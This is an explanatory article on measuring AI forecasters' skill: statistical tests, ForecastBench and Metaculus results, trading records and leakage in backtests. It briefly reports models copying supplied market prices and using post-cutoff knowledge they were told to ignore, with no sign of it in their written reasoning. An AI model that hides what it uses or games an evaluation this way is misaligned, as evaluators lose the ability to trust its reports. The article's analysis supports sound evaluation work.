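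The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* applies it to eight tests, and some apparent effects are no longer significant. With 100 systems, the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.5, which requires 2.4 times as many questions. The system that forecasts 60% against 50% would need about 1,800.

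The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false winner, which may be stricter than an evaluator wants. A buyer shortlisting AI forecasters may accept a few mistakes if most of the list is good. Suppose ten of the 100 systems have a real edge and the record is long enough to detect each with 80% probability. Without correction, the list will contain about eight skilled systems and two lucky ones. If only one of the 100 has a real edge, about three-quarters of the systems that pass will be lucky.

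In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a method for limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of winners that are false. The evaluator calculates how likely each system would be to do at least as well without any edge, then ranks the systems from the lowest probability to the highest. To keep the rate at 5% among 100 systems, the evaluator compares the first probability with 0.05%, the second with 0.1%, the third with 0.15%, and so on. The evaluator then accepts the last system in the ranking that meets its threshold and every system above it. This method requires less evidence than Bonferroni when many systems are good, and nearly as much when very few are.

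Another solution is to test the winner of the first contest alone on new questions, where its earlier luck is no help. This requires another 750 questions for the 60% forecaster, but the usual 5% test is then valid.

### Checking the record as it grows

Buyers and developers look at the scores every week, before the 750th question is reached, and they're tempted to announce a result as soon as the difference becomes significant. Each look is another chance for luck to produce a significant difference. If somebody keeps checking after every question, even a forecaster with no edge will eventually cross the threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

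In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) developed tests that remain valid however often people check the results. In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, they repeatedly checked whether a conventional 95% interval contained the true difference between two forecasters. The chance that it had missed the true difference at least once rose far above 5% and was still rising at the end. In the same simulation, their own intervals, which they call a confidence sequence, never missed it.

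The method can be understood as a series of bets. A statistician starts with one unit of money and bets on each question that forecaster A will score better than forecaster B. The statistician sets up the bets so that the money isn't expected to grow if A is no better on average. In that case, by a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance of the total ever reaching 20 units is at most one in twenty. The statistician can therefore check the total every day and treat a total of 20 as strong evidence that A is better, whenever it occurs. A test in both directions needs two such series of bets, each with a threshold of 40.

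Choe and Ramdas assume only a limit on how much a single question can change the score, not that questions are independent or that either forecaster's skill stays constant. The Brier score has such a limit, but the log score does not and needs an adjustment. However, even when tuned to be as narrow as possible at a planned number of questions, the interval from their simplest formula is about one and a half times as wide as the conventional one at that point. If the results were checked only once, a forecaster would need almost twice as many questions for the same 80% chance of demonstrating an edge, although with repeated checks, one with a larger edge than expected could demonstrate it sooner.

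One comparison covers forecasts for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, made by the statistics website FiveThirtyEight and by betting odds in Las Vegas. The odds had the better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. Their advantage became clear after roughly 10,000 games, or four seasons at about 2,500 games a year. Few kinds of political or scientific questions produce results nearly that often.

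Evidence that one forecaster is better than another can also weaken as more outcomes come in. Choe and Ramdas compared three ways of correcting rain forecasts at four European airports, with between 1,128 and 1,809 days of data at each. They found a significant difference in only four of the twelve comparisons. In Brussels, one method was significantly better than another in 2012, but the evidence then weakened and was not convincing again until 2016.

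These tests work best if each outcome arrives before the next forecast. Choe and Ramdas also provide versions for forecasts made several rounds ahead, but these versions need more evidence. They describe finding a more powerful version as a challenging problem. Forecasts made years ahead are therefore the hardest to monitor.

The table below gives the number of questions a system needs for a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting its skill, if the market price is always 50% and the system's probabilities are correct. The rate of 200 questions a year comes from the four contests mentioned above, and 1,400 is Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's estimate of what Foresight Arena could achieve with 200 rounds of seven questions. The last column assumes that questions come in related groups of ten with a ρ of 0.141. The figures exclude the wait for the last questions to resolve and the extra questions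 needed to allow for many entrants or repeated looks at the results.

| System's forecast | Edge | Independent questions needed | Years at 200 a year | Years at 1,400 a year | Years at 1,400 a year, in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0625 | 94 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 65% | 0.0225 | 320 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 750 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 55% | 0.0025 | 3,100 | 16 | 2.2 | 5 |
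| 52% | 0.0004 | 19,600 | 98 | 14 | 32 |

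## What do the live records of AI forecasters show?

In a live test, AI systems forecast events that have not happened yet, so they cannot already know the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have both run such tests since 2024, comparing AI systems with top human forecasters. The humans led both tests in 2025. By the summer of 2026, neither organisation found a clear difference in accuracy between the best AI systems and the humans, but neither had enough questions to rule out a small lead for one side.

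### ForecastBench

In the Institute's test, ForecastBench, AI systems answer 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. The test includes only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the previous year (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September. For market questions, systems on the main leaderboard also receive the market's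 price, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

Different systems answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a system that beats the market gets a negative score. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates how hard each question was from everyone's results on it, allowing for how well each forecaster did on other questions.

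New systems wait 50 days to join the ForecastBench leaderboard, so that enough of their questions can resolve. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of ForecastBench's public data, cites the Institute's own figures on how stable rankings are by then. On market questions, the correlation between rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there.

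In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI system had 0.101. In January 2026, when the gap was 0.017, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, projected that it would close that November.

### The claim of parity

The gap closed sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The top system, from the forecasting company Cassi, had a p-value of 0.41 when compared with the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market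 questions.

A high p-value shows only that the test failed to find a difference, and this test was not very sensitive. Dominus reports that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, yet these count for half of their overall score. The other half comes from 521 dataset results. A round has only 250 dataset questions, so the 521 results must include the same questions at several forecast horizons, and they provide less evidence than 521 separate events would.

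The Institute acknowledged some of these weaknesses. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it said its comparison grows less reliable over time. It also said the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thought these caveats undermined the claim. In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), it objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which improves their accuracy. The baseline combines the judgments of 39 superforecasters by taking their median, but a median can't reproduce what people learn from discussion or later news.

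The age of the baseline matters mainly because the superforecasters and Cassi's system answered different questions. On market questions, they can be compared through market prices. The superforecasters beat 2024 prices by 0.017, and Cassi's system beat 2026 prices by 0.022. This comparison understates Cassi's result if prices have become more accurate as prediction markets have grown, and overstates it if they have become less accurate. Each margin is also uncertain by about 0.017 either way, much more than the difference between them.

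The published scores make the change in ranking look stranger than it was, because the superforecasters' score fell even though their forecasts stayed the same. The Institute now reports a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi's system by 75.6 to 76.6.

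Dominus traced the fall to the conversion, in which the Institute adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back to each adjusted score before calculating the index. Harder questions raised that average by 37% in four months, which lowered everyone's index. Without the conversion, the superforecasters' edge over the market was 0.017 on both dates, so they had not got worse. The best AI system did improve, from about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better.

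The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline, but no results had appeared by early December.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

Good Judgment's other objection was that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting or copying the market. GPT-4.5, the best AI system on the leaderboard in October 2025, had copied it. Bastani and colleagues found that its market forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. Cassi's system also uses the price, but more selectively. If its own forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This review step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01.

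Systems that receive the price don't always do as well as the price itself. The Institute runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, they typically score 68.1 on the Brier Index with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better.

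The finding that most entries lose to the market is convincing, but the finding that none beat it is less so. Dominus says each entry is compared with the price it was shown, but the scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. Some entries that did not beat the newer price might have beaten the one in their prompt.

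The correction was also too strict to pick out a single exceptional system. Dominus estimated the effect of luck by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.0005. With 527 entries, the best one needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass on its own, and no entry can pass at 0.0005 unless at least six reach it. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 was well above both thresholds.

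Dominus argues that it is fair to judge Cassi and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) without the correction, because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. This holds for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose as its benchmark in 2024, but not for Cassi. The Institute singled out Cassi's system for topping the same leaderboard, and luck may have helped it get there. If none of the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market had an edge, about two would still look significantly better by chance, and two did.

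The American elections of November 2026 provide newer evidence that superforecasters can beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices the day before the vote. These figures assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters led either way. They were more confident than the market that the Democrats would win Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all four. Those races account for about four-fifths of the superforecasters' lead, so it may largely reflect one correct judgment about how the election would go overall.

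### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having its best human forecasters, the Pros, compete in each season of FutureEval that it uses to compare humans and machines. In spring 2026, developers and Metaculus entered 173 AI systems, which it calls bots, in a tournament of 297 questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It selected the ten best bots using the questions the Pros did not answer, then compared this team's median forecast with the Pros' median on the other 99. Luck in qualifying doesn't help a bot in the comparison.

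The head-to-head score is based on the log score, and a negative number means the Pros did better. If the Pros give a 70% chance to an event that happens, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
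| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, then closed almost the whole gap before the next comparison. The two teams' forecasts also seem to have converged. The interval for spring 2026 is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although they come from similar numbers of questions (99 and 93), so the teams' scores on a typical question were much closer together. In July, Good Judgment could still point out that the Pros had won every season by a large margin, because Metaculus did not publish the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), until September.

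The summer result is not stronger evidence of equality than the spring result, even though the gap was smaller and the p-value was 0.935. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the change since spring was far from significant (p = 0.784). The p-value of 0.935 implies the wide interval in the table, so the summer data are consistent with a gap of six points in either direction. The spring data were more precise, but they could not have settled the matter either. If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points, it would take around 1,650 questions, or about 17 seasons, to have a good chance of detecting it.

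Individual Pros still have an advantage over the bots. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. A team can do better than its members because taking the median of their forecasts removes some of their separate errors. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding weak bots eventually makes a team worse. In summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

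Bots have done even better against the wider public. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that an AI system had won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AI systems had come second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner alone, in under 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

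The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval about the best human forecasters, who may not have entered. It also rewards holding an accurate forecast for a long time, which favors a machine that can reread the news on every question every day. De Neufville, whose colleagues at Preseen came third in the spring Cup, compares such contests to exhibition matches. Liang's win may also owe something to luck, as wins did in Aldous's simulated tournaments.

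### Trading profit as a record

Some people prefer to judge AI forecasters by whether they make money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a trader can profit only by being right where the market is wrong. Judging by profit solves the copying problem, since a system that agrees with the market has no reason to trade. The researchers gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, for 57 days from January 2026. The models could search the web and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money.

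These losses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because a trader also pays the difference between the buying and selling prices. Zhang and colleagues put this difference at 2 to 5 cents on a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a contract can be bought at 52 cents or sold at 48, which puts the market's forecast at about 50%, and the system correctly estimates a 52% chance. The system's forecast is better than the market's, but if it buys at 52 cents it will only break even on average, before fees.

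A system can also profit while giving bad probabilities. If the market is at 50%, the true probability is 55% and the system forecasts 80%, it will buy and make an average of 5 cents per contract, before costs. Yet its expected Brier score is 0.06 worse than the market's. The system picked the right side, but someone who relied on the 80% would be badly misled.

Uneven bet sizes make profit a noisier measure of skill. With equal stakes, profit would be about as reliable as counting coin tosses, and the earlier estimate of 780 tosses would apply to a five-point edge at even odds. A proper score counts every question equally, whatever the forecaster's confidence, but traders bet more on some questions than others. Someone who puts half their money on one bet and spreads the rest evenly over 99 others has a record only about as informative as four equal bets. Zhang and colleagues limited each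 model to 15% of its account per market, but a few large bets could still dominate the result.

An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February and down 20.0% a month later. It led the first phase of the experiment, but GLM-4.7 finished ahead of it. Over the same four weeks, the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell whether the models did better on Polymarket because they chose better markets, since they could search the whole exchange there, or because they found more favourable prices. Another Grok model had the best result of the six on Polymarket, a return of zero, because it made no trades.

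The share of bets a trader wins is no better a measure. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost only 0.09%. A trader who buys long shots at 5 cents should expect to lose most of those bets, even with excellent judgment.

Start-ups report much better results. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, which began with $100,000, grew by 6% between June and September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. This gain is hard to interpret without knowing how many bets FutureSearch made. If it had spread the money evenly over 100 independent bets at even odds, luck would typically move the total by about 10% either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made 6% in three days of simulated trading in Prediction Arena, but Zhang and colleagues warn that three days are too few to support any conclusion.

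A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander believed a founder who told him a similar story, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, though he said the second could be luck. By Ville's theorem, a trader with no edge who bets at fair prices has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money by 55,000, as this developer did. His return would be overwhelming evidence of skill if somebody had picked him out before he started. But he came to attention because he won, and if a million people had each risked $35 trying to do the same, we would expect up to about 18 of them to succeed by luck. Few traders bet so aggressively, so skill remains a likely explanation, but how likely depends on how many others tried the same thing and lost.

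## Can a record be built from events that have already happened?

In a backtest, an evaluator takes questions that have already resolved, gives the system only the information available on some earlier date, and scores its forecasts immediately. Hundreds of thousands of resolved questions are available, whereas a live tournament has to wait for its questions to resolve. Traders have long tested statistical rules this way. For example, a trader can apply a rule that buys companies worth less than ten times last year's earnings to the figures for 2005 and see what it would have earned, because the rule contains no knowledge of later events. People can't forget what happened next, so a human trader such as Warren Buffett, the example in FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, can't be tested this way.

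A language model learns about the world from training data that stop at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's data stop in July 2025, so without web access it can't name the winner of New York's mayoral election that November. An evaluator could therefore ask it, long after the vote, how likely Zohran Mamdani was to win. The model would search for polls and articles as usual, but the evaluator would block any page published after, say, 1 September 2025, and then compare the model's probability with the known result.

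The best models usually have training cutoffs within the past year, so their backtests can cover only the last few months. Testing on earlier events requires an older, weaker model. Questions from the same few months may also depend on a handful of large events.

Paleka and colleagues divide the problems with such tests into two groups. Some let the system see information from after the forecast date. Others make a good score a poor guide to how the system would do on real questions.

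### What the model learned in training

Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that it learned nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model said it knew nothing after that date. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The researchers don't consider this proof that the model had learned about later events, because the press had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

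*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to ignore whatever they knew from after a certain date still had a systematic advantage on questions from before their training cutoffs. This was true across several kinds of model and prompt, even when the models' written reasoning showed no sign of later knowledge, so reading the reasoning is not a reliable way to check whether a model used that knowledge.

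Asking models what they know doesn't work either. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on three kinds of monthly American financial data. The models said they couldn't answer questions about the period after the date they believed was their cutoff, but they could answer many of them. The paper recommends measuring where each model's knowledge ends and using only questions about later events. It measured this only for financial data, and a model's knowledge of elections or wars might end at a different date.

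Using only questions that resolve after the model's release is cruder but safer, though it gives up most of the time a backtest saves. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead accept a question for a model only if the forecast date falls on or after the model's published cutoff and before the outcome. They acknowledge that the published date is only a proxy.

Researchers could also train models only on data up to a chosen date. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, has proposed training one on data up to 2019 and asking it to predict things like COVID-19. Such a model could be tested on years of questions whose answers are already known. But the strict-cutoff models in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* are small, so their scores would be little evidence of how well the large models that people use for forecasting perform.

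### What date-filtered search returns

Most backtests of systems that search the web rely on a search engine's date filter or on the publication date a page reports. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they set the filter to the day it opened and collected about 100 pages from Google and 90 from DuckDuckGo. A language model then graded each page from 0 (nothing relevant from after that day) to 4 (the page revealed the answer).

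Google returned at least one page with major leakage for 71% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81%. At least one page revealed the answer directly for 41% of questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

Date filters fail because a page can change after it is published. One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search results included a missile database that went online in 2017 but had entries up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't always help, since one page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which made it easy to infer that there had not been one by 2024.

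El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.108 when it saw only pages with strong or complete leakage, 0.242 when it saw only clean pages, and 0.244 when it saw no pages. The clean pages barely helped, so nearly all its apparent skill came from leaks.

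The effect would be smaller in an ordinary backtest, where many questions have no such page and the system reads the leaky pages among dozens of clean ones. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times. However, its grades matched human grades on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

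Some leakage remains even if every page is old, because today's search engines may rank pages by what later turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A search method that only counts words would avoid this but would probably find worse pages.

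### Filters, archives and replayed markets

One remedy is to have a second language model read the search results and remove any that contain later information. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes such a filter around live web tools. In OracleProto, the filtering model receives the title, address, date and extract of each result, but not the question, so it can't select results that favour the right answer. An audit found leakage in 1.37% of the results that passed the filter.

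*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a written summary of its evidence beside its probability and revises both after each search. To limit leakage, Murphy uses the date filter and the second model, cuts off data series at the forecast date, and blocks the websites that supply the questions' answers. His audit found 1.5% leakage.

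Even these small rates matter because a system reads many results per question. OracleProto allows up to 20 in each attempt, and if leaks were spread at random, about 24% of attempts that used all 20 would contain at least one leak. The true figure is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster on particular questions. Many leaks also do not reveal the answer.

Filters can also make a system look better than it is by removing misleading evidence. Suppose an article predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher added a correction after the event. The filter would remove the whole article, so the system would not receive the prediction that might have misled a forecaster at the time.

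FutureSearch's agents collect 10,000 to 20,000 web pages about each question before the outcome, and later systems search only this archive instead of the live web. Its first set of about 150 questions needed some 1.5 million pages. The archive keeps out later edits, but it limits systems to the pages that earlier agents chose to save. El Lahib and colleagues add that FutureSearch still uses live Google rankings to order the stored pages, which may bring back the ranking problem.

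An archive lets new models answer old questions from the same evidence. For the 1,499 questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, agents gathered the research in October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released later that year, then forecast from GPT-5's research and scored 0.134, compared with GPT-5's 0.149. However, the questions began to resolve in mid-October, so Gemini 3 Pro may have learned some of the answers in training.

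*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays old Polymarket markets using a frozen copy of public Reddit. The system being tested reads only posts from before a chosen date, and Ye and colleagues score its forecast against both the outcome and the market price on that date. The comparison with the price guards against rewarding a model for copying human forecasts it may have seen in training. Users of the prediction site Manifold, for example, had been explaining since May 2023 how likely they thought an AI was to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. As models' training cutoffs move later, evaluators can switch to newer markets. But Reddit is a narrow substitute for the web, and Polymarket's questions lean towards cryptocurrency prices and sport.

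### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks you whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller could not yet know that it was no. Backtests can contain similar questions. For example, a backtest run in 2025 could include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system that can identify the question as part of a 2025 backtest can rule out yes, because that answer could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

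In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues published an influential test set of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could resolve that early only if the war had already started, so its inclusion gave away the answer. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the set's questions and at least 10% of those in another set. They recommend using only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the test whatever happened, which leaves fewer questions.

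Software that writes questions from old news creates a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set was too specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgment. Even simple classifiers got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right. News-based sets also omit questions that people would have asked. If a company closes early in 2025, the press stops covering it, and the software is unlikely to write a question about its revenue that autumn.

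### Tuning on one stretch of history

Developers can rerun a backtest as often as they like with different prompts and keep the version that scores best, but every run uses the same stretch of history. A version that happens to lean towards the winner of the 2024 American election will do well on every question that depended on the result, even if its judgment is no better. Picking the best-scoring version can therefore favour the same overconfidence as a deliberate bet on one candidate, even if nobody intends it.

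Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, with a different forecast date for each. Varying only the resolution dates isn't enough, because if the forecast date stays in September 2024, questions about spring 2025 and autumn 2025 will both depend on the same election.

Training a model on past questions causes another difficulty, because a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries. Developers can put the training questions in date order, but the model then knows nearly everything up to each event and only practises forecasting a short way ahead.

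### The AIA Forecaster

A laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater took unusual care over these problems when it tested its AIA Forecaster (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). Ten AI agents research each question separately, and a supervisor then searches for facts that might settle their disagreements. A formula then pushes the forecast away from 50%, turning 70% into about 81%, for example. In a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the median of the superforecasters. That difference could easily be luck (p = 0.15), so Alur and colleagues claim only that the two are indistinguishable.

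To avoid tuning the formula to the test, the researchers took its setting from earlier theoretical work, although another setting would have scored better. They also had a language model flag search results that contained information from after the forecast date, and estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 1.65% of results did. To test a worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags. This raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, measured before the supervisor and the formula adjusted the forecasts.

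This is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't really the worst case, because questions with one to four flags kept their forecasts and a single page can reveal an answer. The flagging model also missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample. The knowledge cutoff of o3, the underlying model, is unclear too. Alur and colleagues give it as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. If May is correct, the first questions resolved less than two months after the cutoff, while Paleka and colleagues advise a buffer of a few months.

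Alur and colleagues also found a case where leakage invalidated a result. They built a harder backtest of 1,610 forecasts on 322 prediction markets from spring 2025, where the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better). When they tried different underlying models, gpt-oss-120b seemed to beat the others and the market with a score of 0.108. They called this performance "a mirage" after finding that 17% of its news searches had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the benchmark.

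The live check of the AIA Forecaster used markets that were still open, so their outcomes could not leak into the forecasts. The system ran every night for a week in August 2025, and on the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August it scored 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market price (lower is better). This is good evidence that the system can forecast, but not that it beats the market. If its forecasts typically differed from the price by ten percentage points, the standard error of its lead could be as high as 0.0125, which is more than the lead of 0.0109. A test would need about 700 independent markets to have a good chance of confirming a lead of that size. The check also included no superforecasters, so it could not confirm the backtest's main claim.

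The live markets also seem to have tested something different from the ForecastBench backtest. Without search, the system scored 0.361 on the live markets, much worse than always saying 50%. In the backtest, agents without search scored 0.123, only slightly worse than their 0.114 with search.

### Sealing forecasts in advance

Comparing a backtest with live forecasts isn't quite fair, because only the backtested system can benefit from leaked information about the outcomes. Murphy backtested his system on 400 ForecastBench questions from the autumn of 2025, and it did better than rival systems that had submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known.

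If every forecaster commits before the outcomes are known, none of them can learn the answers. However, publishing the forecasts lets rivals copy them, while keeping them private lets a forecaster change or hide them later. A method called commit-and-reveal avoids both problems. On Foresight Arena, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use it as follows:

1. The organisers choose the markets for a round and set a deadline.
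2. Each system writes down its probabilities and adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret.
3. The system puts the round number, probabilities and salt through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the data, or find other data with the same fingerprint.
4. Before the deadline, the system posts only the fingerprint on a blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can easily alter.
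5. After the deadline, the system publishes its probabilities and salt. A program on the blockchain recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it matches.
6. The program scores the forecasts once the markets resolve.

Foresight Arena records probabilities in hundredths of a percentage point, so a forecast on a single market has only 10,001 possible values. Without the salt, a rival could discover the forecast by calculating the fingerprint of every value and seeing which matched.

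The fingerprints discourage selective reporting because they show how many forecasts a forecaster made. A firm that posted 50 fingerprints could still refuse to open the 20 forecasts that did badly, but everyone would see that 20 were missing, and a tournament could give each of those the worst possible score. If the rules require forecasters to open their forecasts before the outcomes are known, the firm won't know which ones to hide.

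This doesn't stop anyone from entering many times under different names. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a person with 1,024 accounts could seal a different set from each and later show only the account that got everything right. Organisers therefore need to know who is behind each account.

Sealing also helps forecasters who want to keep their forecasts secret for a while. On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch's agents forecast the revenue, margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500 index. FutureSearch reports that a simulated portfolio based on these forecasts had returned 26.6% by May 2026, against 16.9% for the index. A firm with such forecasts could post a fingerprint of them on the first day, keep its picks private while they were valuable, and still prove later when it had made them.

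The main drawback of live forecasting is that it takes time. The AIA team got 64 resolved markets from a week of live forecasting, and 1,610 scored forecasts from its harder backtest. Developers will therefore keep using backtests to choose between versions of a system. But they may choose the version that is best at exploiting leaks, as gpt-oss-120b was, so they should also test that version with sealed forecasts on new questions.

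## Can a forecaster pass the tests without knowing anything?

Sealing a forecast proves when somebody made it, but not that they knew anything about the event. Game theorists have asked whether a test can separate experts from people who know only how the test works. Olszewski (2015) calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing" in *Calibration and Expert Testing*. The field began with proofs that if a test passes everyone who forecasts with the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can often pass it too. The easiest test to fool is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Faking a large lead over a good baseline, such as a market price, is much harder.

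### Calibration without knowledge

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who states the true probabilities will almost certainly be calibrated in the long run, and so pass a calibration test. His proof makes no assumption about what produces the outcomes, so a tester can check a weather forecaster's calibration without a theory of the weather.

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give a simple version in which the forecaster says only 25% or 75%. The test is lenient, requiring only that in the long run it rains on at least half of the 75% days and at most half of the 25% days.

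The forecaster keeps two running totals. The shortfall is how far the number of rainy days falls below half of the days when the forecaster said 75%. The excess is how far the number of rainy days rises above half of the days when the forecaster said 25%. If there is no shortfall, the forecaster says 75%, and if there is no excess, the forecaster says 25%. If there is both a shortfall and an excess, the forecaster picks at random, and the chance of saying 25% is the shortfall divided by the sum of the two.

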